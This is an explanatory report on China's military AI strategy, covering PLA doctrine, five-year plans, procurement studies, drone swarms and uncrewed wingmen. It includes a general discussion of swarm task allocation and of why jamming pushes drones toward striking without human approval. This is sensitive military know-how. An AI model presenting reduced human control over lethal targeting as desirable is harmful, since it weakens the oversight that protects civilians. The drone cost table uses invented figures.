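# China's pursuit of military AI for asymmetric advantage and its internal advocates of arms control

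## How does China make policy on military AI?

Since the late 2010s, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has put artificial intelligence (AI) near the centre of its modernization. Its planners want AI in drones and command posts, and expect it to weaken American military strengths at lower cost than matching them weapon for weapon. Over the same period, Chinese diplomats, scholars and officials have warned of an AI arms race and asked other governments to negotiate limits.

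Chinese leaders expressed both positions in the summer of 2026. On 30 July Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, to expand the military use of unmanned and intelligent technologies and gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). Seven weeks later the defence minister, Dong Jun, who holds a very different kind of power from Xi, opened a forum in Beijing by urging governments to hold security dialogues on AI and set rules for it, according to The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*.

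### Who commands and who negotiates

Xi is China's president, the Party's general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026). The chairmanship matters most for the PLA because the Commission is the Party body that commands the armed forces, so soldiers answer to the Party and not to the civilian government. Xi said at the July session, "The barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command," as translated in Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026).

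That session was one of the Politburo's semi-regular study meetings, at which an expert lectures the leadership on a chosen topic. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, analysts watch these meetings because the topic can indicate what the leaders consider important. The lecturer in July, Sun Zheng, came from the Commission's own strategic planning office and also made policy suggestions, so the advice on military modernization at that session came from inside the military command.

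Spending follows the same line of authority. The legislature approves a defence budget each March, but the armed forces explain what the money is for. On 10 March 2026 Zhang Xiaogang, spokesman for the military's delegation to the legislature, listed AI-driven modernization among the priorities for new defence spending. Guo (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper Global Times that no earlier list of spending priorities had included it (*国防支出首提“智能化”*).

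The PLA's research bodies sit below the Commission. The Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University study how future wars might work, and the National Defense University also trains senior commanders. The National University of Defense Technology does engineering research. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019) described two Beijing centres under that university, one for unmanned systems and one for AI. Both were set up in early 2018, and each already had more than 100 researchers, working on subjects such as robotics, communications and networks for drone swarms. That made the AI centre one of the larger government AI laboratories in the world, though the Chinese company SenseTime alone had roughly 600 research staff at the time.

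Large state-owned defence firms turn the research into weapons. Their executives also try to influence policy, but the PLA decides what to order. In 2018 Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third-largest defence company, told the Beijing forum where Dong later spoke that ever greater military use of AI was "inevitable". Zeng had a commercial interest in that outcome.

Much of China's AI talent works in companies and universities with no military role. The government tries to draw on it through military-civil fusion, a policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve military needs, and vice versa. Xi set up a commission to push the policy in 2017, but progress has been slower than the policy's fame abroad suggests. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* notes that in 2019 the PLA's own newspaper reported slow or stalled uptake in some regions, and that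 in 2025 officials were still simplifying the certificates a civilian firm needs before it can sell to the military. The current five-year plan adds "green channels", or fast-track procedures, for civilian technology, which Tang takes as a hint that the ordinary route still does not work well.

The Foreign Ministry is outside this chain. Its arms control department prepares China's positions on weapons agreements and represents the country abroad, including at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its diplomats can table a proposal or accept a text, but they have no troops or weapons budget and cannot cancel a PLA programme. The Defence Ministry's role is more diplomatic than its name suggests. The Straits Times called Dong China's "top military diplomat", and the Commission commands the forces without going through his ministry.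 Outsiders know little about how far the PLA shapes the Foreign Ministry's positions before a negotiation begins.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

PLA writers divide modern war into three stages, according to Iida's review of Chinese military publications in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*. In mechanized warfare, armies win by using materials and energy to destroy people and equipment, as when a tank force breaks through a front line. In informatized warfare, the side with better information wins, and may do so without much physical destruction, for instance by paralysing the enemy's chain of command with a cyberattack. In the third stage, intelligentized warfare, AI shapes weapons, command and information. In 2019, researchers at the Academy of Military Science used air defence as an example. They argued that an AI system should have the authority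 to direct the fight because humans react too slowly, but that people should remain in direct command in politically sensitive situations.

Chinese authors disagree about how new the third stage is. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University compare it to the arrival of gunpowder and steam power, each of which made older kinds of army obsolete. Wang Li, who works for a state electronics company, sees AI as the next step in informatization, which is already under way. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a middle position. He considers AI a kind of information technology and says that whether it proves revolutionary depends on how far it develops.

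The disagreement matters because if AI warfare grows out of informatized warfare, an army with poor networks and poor data cannot jump straight to it. Official policy leans toward this view, since it directs the PLA to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. Zhang Junshe, a military commentator whom Guo interviewed in March 2026, said the PLA had basically completed mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just begun intelligentization.

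### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 plan

In 2015, China's defence white paper, a public statement of military policy, still built strategy around a shift towards informatized war. AI entered national policy through the civilian government in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan for the whole economy. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and set a target for China's AI industry to be among the world's best by 2020. Two regional governments each promised 100 billion yuan, then about $14.7 billion, and CNAS estimated total government spending at tens of billions of dollars.

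Defence was a small but explicit part of the plan. The State Council wanted AI built quickly into defence innovation and saw a "historic opportunity" to leapfrog rivals by skipping a generation of technology in which they lead. The plan did not mention arms races, but it promised more international cooperation on AI laws and rules, so Chinese policy has from the beginning combined military ambition with an offer to negotiate.

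The military's public statements soon caught up. In October 2018 Major General Ding Xiangrong, of the Central Military Commission's general office, said China meant to narrow the gap with the most advanced militaries by exploiting a revolution in information and intelligent technology. The 2019 defence white paper put the idea into formal policy language, stating in its official English text, which War on the Rocks quotes, that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The same sentence describes war as still evolving towards informatized warfare, which places intelligent warfare some way off.

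In August 2020 the National Defense University issued a revised *Science of Military Strategy*, a core textbook for senior officers. Joel Wuthnow's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief, compares it with the 2017 edition. The structure had barely changed, but most of the chapters on individual services now listed intelligentization among the capabilities to build, and the navy chapter's section on equipment had been rewritten to include it. The textbook gave the shift from informatized to intelligentized war as one reason for the revision. Even so, Wuthnow did not think the new edition was a fundamental rethinking of Chinese strategy. It still described present-day war as "informationized local wars" with intelligentized features.

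In October 2022, Xi told the 20th Party Congress, the Party's highest gathering, that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, shows the order in which Chinese institutions act. The Party's Central Committee approved a list of priorities in October 2025, and the more detailed outline from the National People's Congress, China's legislature, built on that list, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The State Council submitted its draft on 5 March 2026. The Congress adopted it a week later, at the close of its session, according to Nishanth P in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*. The plan contains orders to build unmanned and intelligent forces faster, develop ways to counter an enemy's, and make more use of military data. Tang found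 that no earlier five-year plan under Xi had mentioned an "intelligentized military system".

Xi's remarks to the Politburo in July closely follow this plan, including its references to unmanned technology, the network information system and the intelligent military system. He was pressing the leadership to carry out a policy it had already approved. It is uncertain how much the policy will achieve. Tang thinks full implementation could bring a significant leap in combat power, but also notes that much of the defence language repeats earlier plans, which suggests that the earlier efforts fell short.

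### What counts as restraint

An asymmetric approach means attacking a stronger opponent's weak points with different and usually cheaper means, instead of matching its forces. For example, a navy that cannot match American aircraft carriers might build cheap unmanned submarines to threaten them.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. One example is a drone that searches an area and strikes whatever its software identifies as a target. Even an advanced drone is not autonomous in this sense if a pilot steers it by radio. Diplomats call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and governments disagree about which weapons the term covers.

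Arms control means agreed limits on the development, possession or use of weapons. The limits may be binding, as in a treaty, or rest on a political promise. A hotline between two defence ministries does not limit weapons, so it is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding.

The people within China's system who advocate negotiated limits on military AI include diplomats, scholars at state institutions and some PLA researchers. They do not openly oppose military modernization. In 2018, a senior scholar at a PLA think tank told a private meeting that he supported something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robots, which the PLA was developing at the time. CNAS found that most of the leadership worried about an arms race but also regarded greater military use of AI as inevitable.

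### How outsiders know

Official texts are the best guide to what the leadership wants done, but a poor guide to what the PLA has achieved. Some of the most important are secret, including the Commission's military strategic guidelines, the core of Chinese strategy, which it has not published in recent years. English versions can also omit important material. Xinhua's longer Chinese account of the July session, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), reports that Xi also told ministries and local governments to give the armed forces strong support and called for closer work between military and civilian bodies, known as military-civil fusion. Xinhua left that passage out of its English version.

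Military textbooks and journals are more detailed but less authoritative. *Science of Military Strategy* is teaching material, not doctrine, although China Brief thinks it probably draws on non-public documents. Foreign readers often use an English version from the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words* series, which was produced with machine translation, so any argument that depends on a single English word should be checked against the original. PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, is useful because it publishes articles by officers who disagree with each other. But an officer's prediction that machines will command battles is an opinion, and the editors may have printed it to encourage their own side or worry another.

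Procurement notices, in which PLA units and military laboratories invite bids from suppliers, are closer to practice. A notice shows what a unit wanted and when, but not whether the supplier delivered or the product worked, and the most sensitive purchases are never posted publicly. Other evidence of demand also leaves delivery uncertain. The Straits Times reported that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips, but not how many chips they obtained.

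Interviews can reveal opinions that people would not publish. Allen's study rests partly on four trips to China in the second half of 2018, during which he met diplomats, heads of military AI research organizations and company executives. People in such meetings know they are talking to a foreigner, and some will be passing on a message. Readers usually cannot check what an unnamed official said. Allen also warned that any generalization about such a large leadership would oversimplify.

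Parades and videos show China's military hardware but reveal little about its software. Experts told Euronews in *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) that the extent of China's military AI remained unclear despite public displays of autonomous drones and "robot dogs". As of September 2026, public sources did not make clear which AI models the PLA uses.

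## Why do Chinese strategists expect AI to offset American military strengths?

The PLA prepares above all for a war with the United States. *Overtaking on the Curve?* (2023), Lee's study of Chinese defence AI, explains that American intervention is the main obstacle to a successful Chinese attack on Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. China is therefore building ships, aircraft and missiles to match the American ones while also looking for ways around American strengths. AI could help with both, but strategists hope for a cheap shortcut from the second.

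Chinese strategists rarely set out this reasoning as a single argument. Foreign analysts have pieced it together from speeches, interviews and PLA writings.

### The argument step by step

American power in the western Pacific depends on a fairly small number of expensive ships and aircraft, and on the networks that connect them. CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), co-written by the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, describes how such a "battle network" works. Sensors find a target, a command system interprets their reports and picks a response, and a missile, bomb or jammer carries it out. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used such a network to rout the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign after five weeks of bombing. In 1996, after China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups there. The PLA could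 not stop them or even track them.

Matching American forces takes decades. In the 1990s the PLA's sensors could not find distant targets, its command systems could not combine information from different sources, and most of its weapons had crude guidance or none. Chinese defence spending grew by at least 620 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2015, or about 11 percent a year. Even so, under the official timetable the PLA has until 2035 to finish modernizing and until 2050 to become a "world class military", which Lee takes to mean one on a par with America's.

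AI offers a quicker route because it makes cheap weapons more useful. One small drone poses little threat to a warship, but a swarm of drones that coordinate with one another can attack from several directions at once and keep going after losing some of its members. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, noted that attacking with a swarm also costs less than defending against one. An exhibit at China's Military Museum shows a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier.

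The United States could build swarms too, so the argument holds only if it is slow to do so. In Gregory Allen's 2018 interviews for CNAS, a Chinese think tank scholar said China expected the United States to spend too much on maintaining and upgrading mature systems, and too little on new ones that could make them obsolete. Companies earn money from carriers and stealth aircraft, and politicians protect those programs.

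A country with less existing technology to protect can adopt new technology first. Chinese planners call this leapfrog development, and the usual comparison is with mobile phones, which spread quickly in countries that had few landlines to replace. If the theory is right, America's lead in stealth aircraft, carriers and precision weapons will become a handicap. Allen concluded that China saw military AI research as a cheaper and easier way to threaten American power than building its own versions of American systems.

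The claim about American habits has the least support. It is a forecast of another country's politics, and Allen attributes it to one unnamed scholar, although some American critics of the Pentagon have made the same complaint.

Allen's main example of leapfrogging was the uncrewed submarine. Radio waves barely travel through seawater, so a deeply submerged vessel without a crew needs software that can navigate and make choices without remote control. It needs no living quarters, and a commander can accept losing it. The Star's *China military develops robotic submarines to launch a new era* (2018) described Chinese plans for large, "relatively low-cost" robotic submarines that would scout, lay mines or make suicide attacks on enemy ships. According to Allen, China regarded such vessels as a cheap way to threaten carrier groups and project power far from its coast, and pursued the technology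 through espionage as well as investment. The scientists involved expected the submarines to be in service in the early 2020s. That may have been optimistic, since CSIS's *Building Undersea Power* reported that the Chinese navy was still testing two uncrewed submarines off the southern island of Hainan in September 2025.

### Narrowing the gap or overtaking

General Ding Xiangrong and Zeng Yi, an executive at the state weapons maker NORINCO, described different ambitions on consecutive days at Beijing's Xiangshan Forum in October 2018. Ding's stated aim was to narrow the gap with the most advanced militaries, which is a goal for an army that considers itself behind. Zeng said AI would "bring about a leapfrog development" in military technology.

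Zeng's forecasts were also much bolder. He said that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting," and expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025. He compared existing equipment to the human hand and future AI systems to the brain. He suggested that an "AI cluster" might replace the current human-dominated command structure, but did not explain how this would work.

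Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi had more authority on the subject than Zeng because he directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission. By 2017 he was urging the PLA to use AI for *wandao chaoche*, or "overtaking on the curve". A driver who takes a tighter line through a bend can pass a faster car that has to slow down. In Liu's use, the bend is the change from informatized to intelligentized war. Kania translates the phrase more loosely as an opportunity "to change paradigms". In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, she quotes Liu calling AI "a rare strategic opportunity" for China to leapfrog.

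Liu also warned that China could fall further behind: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" The PLA had failed to keep pace when information technology changed warfare, and its officers feared a repeat. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing "technological generation gap" (Kania 2020, *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*). Fear of the United States therefore explains some of the investment that outsiders read as confidence. Some PLA authors are more cautious about AI, reminding colleagues that it is not "all powerful", and want the military to choose uses that meet a real operational need.

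### The assassin's mace

Chinese strategists were interested in American weak points before they were interested in AI. Since the 1990s, Chinese leaders and officers have spoken of *shashoujian*, usually translated as "assassin's mace" or "trump card". In the folklore behind the term, a hero uses such a weapon to defeat a much stronger enemy. Jiang Zemin, then chairman of the Central Military Commission, wanted the weapons that "the enemy is most fearful of". Chinese military writers have applied the term to sea mines and anti-ship ballistic missiles, both of which cost far less than the carriers they threaten.

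Specialists disagree about whether "assassin's mace" (shashoujian) names a real category of weapon. The American analysts Michael Pillsbury and Jason Bruzdzinski treat it as a technical term for weapons that a weaker side builds to beat a superior one. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks it is an everyday idiom, close to "silver bullet". Chinese sports commentators use it for a team's key goal-scorer, and it appears in romantic advice columns. Robert Work and his co-author at CNAS define it more narrowly, as secret capabilities that the PLA holds back until a war begins.

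The dispute over the term "assassin's mace" affects how much readers can infer from Chinese texts. If Johnston is right, an officer who applies the term to drone swarms means only that they would work very well, and the phrase is not evidence of a secret programme. Swarms fit the CNAS definition poorly anyway, because a state electronics company publicized its swarm of 67 drones at the Zhuhai air show in 2016. Kania's more modest claim, that the PLA's habit of targeting American vulnerabilities will probably carry over into AI, could be true whatever the term means.

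### What the PLA took from the Third Offset

Chinese strategists also learned from the Pentagon's offset strategies, which use an advantage in one area to make up for a disadvantage in another. In the 1950s President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons because he did not want to pay for an army as large as the Soviet one. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States turned to guided weapons and the sensors that direct them to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces.

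The Third Offset ran from 2014 to 2018. It aimed to use new technology to offset the recent military advances of China and Russia, according to RAND (2021), and Robert Work was its most important champion inside the Pentagon. The Jamestown Foundation's *China & the Third Offset* lists AI, hypersonic weapons, lasers and advanced computing among its technologies.

PLA scholars followed the strategy closely but disagreed about its purpose. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, opens by quoting Wang Li, the researcher at a state electronics company, who wrote that Washington had announced the strategy to widen its lead. He concluded that China "urgently needs to catch up". Fan's *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* reports that some Chinese analysts thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race,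 or a hoax to hide American weaknesses. Others accepted it as a real attempt to keep America's technological superiority.

Kania concludes in her Hoover essay that the American Third Offset programme intensified China's own. The Pentagon had started the Third Offset out of concern that Chinese missiles and battle networks were eroding its lead, so each side could describe its spending as a response to the other's.

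Work and his co-author go further and argue that China has had its own offset strategy since the 1990s, aimed at America's advantage in technology, much as American offset strategies were aimed at the Soviet advantage in numbers. In their account, the PLA competes first from inferiority, then rough parity, and finally superiority. They list AI as one of five lines of effort, alongside industrial espionage, attacks on command networks, long-range missiles and secret weapons. They acknowledge that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way and that their own account reconstructs the plan in hindsight. Work had also spent years pressing the Pentagon to respond to China, so he writes partly as an advocate.

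Other American writers doubted that AI would give either the United States or China a lasting advantage. A 2018 article from NDU Press found AI's value as an offset "not obvious" and questioned whether the United States would keep a lead in it. A 2017 essay in The Strategy Bridge considered it unlikely that either country would hold an enduring technological advantage.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows why cheap drones appeal to military planners. Suppose 200 drones costing $50,000 each attack a group of warships. The ships carry 96 interceptor missiles costing $2 million each, and the crews fire each missile at a different drone, with a 90% chance of destroying it.

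On average the missiles destroy 96 × 0.9 = 86.4 drones, so about 114 get through. The attacker has spent 200 × $50,000 = $10 million. The defender has spent 96 × $2 million = $192 million, or about 19 times as much, and has no missiles left.

Running out of missiles may matter more than the price gap, since a navy would gladly spend $192 million to save a ship worth billions. Better missiles would hardly help, because 104 drones would still get through even if every missile hit.

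So far the example has involved no AI. If a pilot steers each drone by radio, the attacker needs 200 pilots and 200 working radio links. If the ships jam the signals and 160 drones lose contact and crash, the defenders can fire two missiles at each of the remaining 40. Each drone has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 probability of surviving both, so on average fewer than one gets through.

Software that can fly the drone and recognize a ship without a radio link would keep all 200 drones in the attack. If it also let one person supervise 20 drones, the attack would need ten operators instead of 200. Kania found a Chinese patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones, so engineers were already working on this by 2017. The extra sensors and processors would raise the attacker's costs, but only to $15 million even at $75,000 a drone.

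The same calculation can favour the defender. Suppose the ships carry small interceptor drones that cost $30,000 each and have only a 0.7 chance of a kill, and they fire two at every attacker. They need 400 interceptors, which cost $12 million in total, less than the attack. Each attacking drone has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of survival, so about 18 of the 200 get through.

| Case (all figures invented) | Drones that reach the defences | Average number that get through | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost |
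|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 drones, no jamming | 200 | 114 | $10 million | $192 million |
| Remotely piloted drones, with jamming | 40 | Fewer than 1 | $10 million | $160 million |
| Autonomous drones, with jamming | 200 | 114 | $15 million | $192 million |
| Autonomous drones against cheap interceptors | 200 | 18 | $15 million | $12 million |

Range is another problem for the attacker. A $50,000 drone may be able to cross the Taiwan Strait, but it probably cannot reach a carrier far out in the Pacific. A ship, submarine or large aircraft would have to bring it closer, which adds to the cost of the attack. If the defenders destroy that vehicle before it launches its drones, they destroy the drones too. The PLA has tended to deal with distance by building longer-range weapons, which is more expensive. In the interview *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), Work says that Chinese designers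 consistently try to build weapons that outrange American ones.

Small drones also carry small warheads. One could wreck a radar or a parked aircraft but would be unlikely to sink a large warship. The damage might still be enough if the aim is to put the ship out of action for a few weeks.

### Is China still the weaker side?

Allen accepted that the PLA, like the American military, has reasons to protect old equipment, but he thought they were much weaker. Chinese military spending had tripled between 2007 and 2017, and people in China generally understood that many existing weapons were obsolete and had to be retired anyway. This part of the argument is weaker now because China has since bought a great deal of expensive new equipment. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, called China's undersea build-up, which includes nuclear-powered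 and nuclear-armed submarines, arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. Officers who command new submarines have as much reason to defend their budgets as their American counterparts do.

The prediction that the United States would neglect cheap weapons looks weaker too. Autonomous weapons were already part of the Third Offset. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years. It presented the programme as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. The United States still spends far more on carriers, submarines and crewed aircraft than on such systems, so the Chinese scholar whom Allen interviewed was partly right.

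American officials were worried about drone numbers because China leads the world in drone manufacturing and is better able to produce cheap drones in bulk. By the time of Allen's study, the Chinese company DJI had 74 percent of the consumer drone market, although about 35 percent of the value of its parts came from the United States, mostly from chips. By 2020, China also led exports of larger military drones. Kania attributed this partly to low prices and partly to China's willingness to sell to armed forces that American firms could not or would not supply.

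To invade Taiwan, the PLA would have to cross about 130 kilometres of sea at the narrowest point, with many of its troops in large, costly ships that Taiwan and the United States could attack with cheap drones.

Much of what the PLA does is still asymmetric in method, but "asymmetric" in the sense of a weak side facing a strong one describes China less well each year. Kania wrote in 2017 that China was "no longer in a position of technological inferiority" and might be moving from targeting American vulnerabilities to competing directly in innovation. RAND (2026) describes AI as central to the PLA's goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century.

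PLA officers would probably reply that they are still behind in the areas that matter most. They call the United States the "powerful adversary", and Lee found that Chinese assessments often rank the PLA below the American military in the use of AI, and sometimes below the Russian one. The PLA has also lacked combat experience for decades, and drone factories do not provide it. The officers could add that American purchases of cheap drones show Liu was right about the bend in the road. They could also defend the expensive submarines and ships, because official policy is to develop mechanized, informatized and intelligentized forces together, and large vessels can carry small drones into range. This reply is coherent, but the PLA would lose much of the promised saving because it would be paying for the large vessels as well as the drones.

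## What AI-enabled weapons is the Chinese military developing and buying?

The PLA's requests to suppliers are the fullest public record of what it wants from AI. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, analysed more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). They also wrote about the requests in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs.

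The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems such as warships or missiles. Many of the requests they describe are for software that helps forces find and follow a target, and the weapon that then hits the target may contain no AI.

### How the researchers chose the requests

The PLA units that posted the documents hoped especially to reach firms with no history of military work. Some of the documents were open tenders or requests for price quotations, and others announced planned purchases. The team used keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out the AI-related documents from a larger collection. The model also translated the documents into English. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the original Chinese of the requests they analysed.

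The figure of 9,000 is based on a broad definition of "AI-related." The definition excludes medical systems but includes hardware that might run AI, such as specialized chips, and projects that only collect or label data. The figure is therefore not a count of AI weapons, or even of AI systems.

The researchers chose not to count requests by task or technique because some documents were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. The study therefore doesn't show what share of the requests concerned submarines or what share concerned deepfakes. The researchers judge from wide reading that the PLA seems to emphasize countering American strengths at sea and in space. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to individual requests because the material is sensitive, so outsiders will find this judgement hard to check.

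The study also covers only part of the collection. It focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites to later reports. The Foreign Affairs article covers robots and swarms more broadly, but in much less detail.

| Area | Examples of what PLA units requested |
|---|---|
| Command | Software to predict political events from news and social media; a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles |
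| Targets at sea | Tracking of ships with data from several sensors; recognition of submarines by sonar; better homing for torpedoes |
| Targets on land | Detection of camouflaged people; help for missiles in telling a target from its background |
| Space | Calculation of satellites' orbits; recognition of what a satellite is and which way it is facing |
| Influence | Systems that make deepfakes and systems that detect them |
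| Surveillance | Face and gait recognition; robot dogs; one order for over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones |
| Communications and cyber | Networks for swarms of different kinds of drone; jamming of satellite signals; detection of network intruders |

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned damage assessment. This may be because officers choose the weapon and order the strike themselves, or because the PLA gives the more sensitive work to large state firms under secret contracts.

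### What a request cannot show

Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think many were trials, and that the PLA may not have expected all of them to succeed. Buying this way lets a military test many ideas cheaply and drop the failures. But many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the newest companies.

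The CSET study cautions that a request for equipment does not prove that the PLA has adopted it. The Foreign Affairs article says that "the PLA is delivering", but its examples are a swarm programme and requests for robots, which show development and demand but not that soldiers have the equipment.

Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analysed 2,857 award notices from the same two years. They found that close to three-quarters of the 338 suppliers they studied reported no state ownership ties, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010. The firms without reported state ties won 764 contracts, more than either of the study's other two groups of suppliers. The PLA is therefore buying some AI products from outside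 the traditional arms industry, although award notices cannot show how well those products perform.

Earlier work by CSET found 343 AI equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. The newer figures are much larger, but the studies used different samples and methods, so the difference does not measure growth.

### The September 2025 parade

At China's Victory Day parade in September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft.

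A parade is poor evidence that troops can use the weapons on display, because a finished drone, an early prototype and an empty shell can look much the same on the back of a truck. The Washington Times (2026) reported a statement by General Adams, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, that the new arms on show included some already deployed and others still in development.

The latest annual assessment of the PLA by the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), mostly covers 2024, so it does not assess the parade. But it covers the November 2024 air show at Zhuhai, where Chinese firms promoted several of the same kinds of weapon. According to the report, the AI features on offer there were either promised for the future or modest functions for narrow uses.

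Its analysts also looked at uncrewed systems that Chinese firms advertised as using AI to navigate and to coordinate with one another. Most were not autonomous weapons, because people generally still had to program fixed targets in advance, pilot the machines remotely or give them extensive instructions. The software may have improved since 2024. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, the same assessment concluded that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for intelligentized warfare and was studying the war in Ukraine for useful practices.

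### Drone swarms

The simplest way to organize a swarm is to have a single computer give every drone its orders. The whole attack then fails if the enemy destroys that computer or jams its signals.

Engineers can avoid the weak point by letting the drones divide the work among themselves, for instance by automated auction. Suppose drones A and B have found a radar and a missile launcher. A is 4 km from the radar and 6 km from the launcher, while B is 5 km from the radar and 9 km from the launcher. Each drone broadcasts its distances as bids, and the lowest bid wins. A bids 4 for the radar and wins it, so B takes the launcher. If the defenders shoot A down, the other drones stop receiving its messages, and B or another drone can take over the radar.

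The result is workable but not always the best. In this example, the two drones fly 4 + 9 = 13 km in total, but they would have flown 6 + 5 = 11 km if A had taken the launcher and B the radar. More elaborate methods let the drones trade tasks over several rounds of messages, which produces better plans but needs more radio traffic.

If the enemy jams the radios before the drones can exchange bids, each drone has only its own distances to go on and heads for the nearer target. For both drones that is the radar, so neither attacks the launcher. To prevent this, designers can assign each drone a sector before take-off, give it a camera to track its neighbours, or program it with rules for losing radio contact. All of these leave more decisions to the drone.

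If an operator must approve every strike, a drone that loses contact due to jamming has to turn back, wait for the signal to return or attack without permission. Turning back or waiting gives the defender much of what it wanted from the jamming, so a military that expects heavy jamming has a practical reason to let drones attack on their own.

The pressure is weaker when the target cannot move. Planners can load the coordinates of a runway or fuel depot before launch, as they do for a cruise missile, so the drone does not have to select a target. Ships and mobile missile launchers may move before the drone arrives, so it needs either a radio link to a person or software that can recognize them.

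The PLA is working on several of the technologies that drone swarms need. Some of the requests that CSET studied were for data links within mixed swarms, and the system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once would also suit a large group of drones. In other notices, the PLA sought large quantities of small, cheap drones. At Zhuhai in 2024, Chinese firms exhibited truck-mounted drone launchers and aircraft that could release swarms in flight, but the Department of War considered the advanced swarming manoeuvres a claim about future capability.

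The Diplomat's *Machines in the Alleyways* describes PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms that would fight in cities, particularly in a war over Taiwan, with AI making battlefield decisions under minimal human oversight. Buildings block radio signals, so the swarms need more autonomy there, but civilians and soldiers are close together, which makes a mistaken attack more likely.

*New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a PLA exercise using a related system, the Intelligent Precision Strike System from the state arms maker Norinco. The system sends out drones, uses their data to track targets and plan strikes, passes firing information to the weapons, and carries out follow-up strikes. Because it covers almost every step of targeting, the human role depends on whether an officer must approve the plan before anyone fires. An exercise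 is a stronger sign of progress than an air show, but the PLA chooses the conditions, and nobody tries to deceive the drones as a real enemy would.

Swarms have been requested, displayed and tested, but public evidence does not establish that the PLA has fielded one that picks its own targets.

### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with piloted jets

A "loyal wingman" or "collaborative combat aircraft" is an uncrewed jet that accompanies a piloted one. It might scout ahead, jam enemy radars or carry extra missiles, and the commander can send it into areas that would be dangerous for a pilot.

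The AI on an uncrewed wingman has to keep the aircraft in formation, avoid collisions and turn a short order, such as "search that area", into a flight path. It has to do this with little help because the pilot directing it is busy flying and fighting. Chinese designers seem to want a second crew member to direct the wingmen. At the Zhuhai airshow in 2024, they showed a model of a two-seat J-20 stealth fighter that could control them. The person in the back seat can assign tasks and approve the use of weapons over a shorter radio link than a link to a ground base.

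In 2024, the Department of War listed the wingmen's AI among the features claimed for the future. China displayed uncrewed jets of this type at a parade in 2025. Neither event showed a wingman fighting alongside a piloted aircraft, so they are evidence of a programme under development, not of a force in service.

China is also building ships and aircraft that could later work with drones. In December 2024 it launched its first Type 076, an amphibious assault ship that has an electromagnetic catapult and will probably carry drones. That month two Chinese companies each made the first test flight of a prototype for a new generation of combat aircraft. The Department expects these aircraft to be able to guide drones and to enter service by 2035.

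Some large Chinese drones are already flying from operational bases. Observers saw a WZ-9 Divine Eagle operating intermittently from an airfield on the South China Sea in December 2024, and the Department judged the type semi-operational. These observations do not show how much AI the aircraft uses.

### Ground robots

The PLA has asked manufacturers and researchers for robot dogs, humanoid robots, and the software to run them. The notices that CSET describes in detail sought robot dogs for observation and surveillance. The same collection of notices included a general request for a "surveillance robot."

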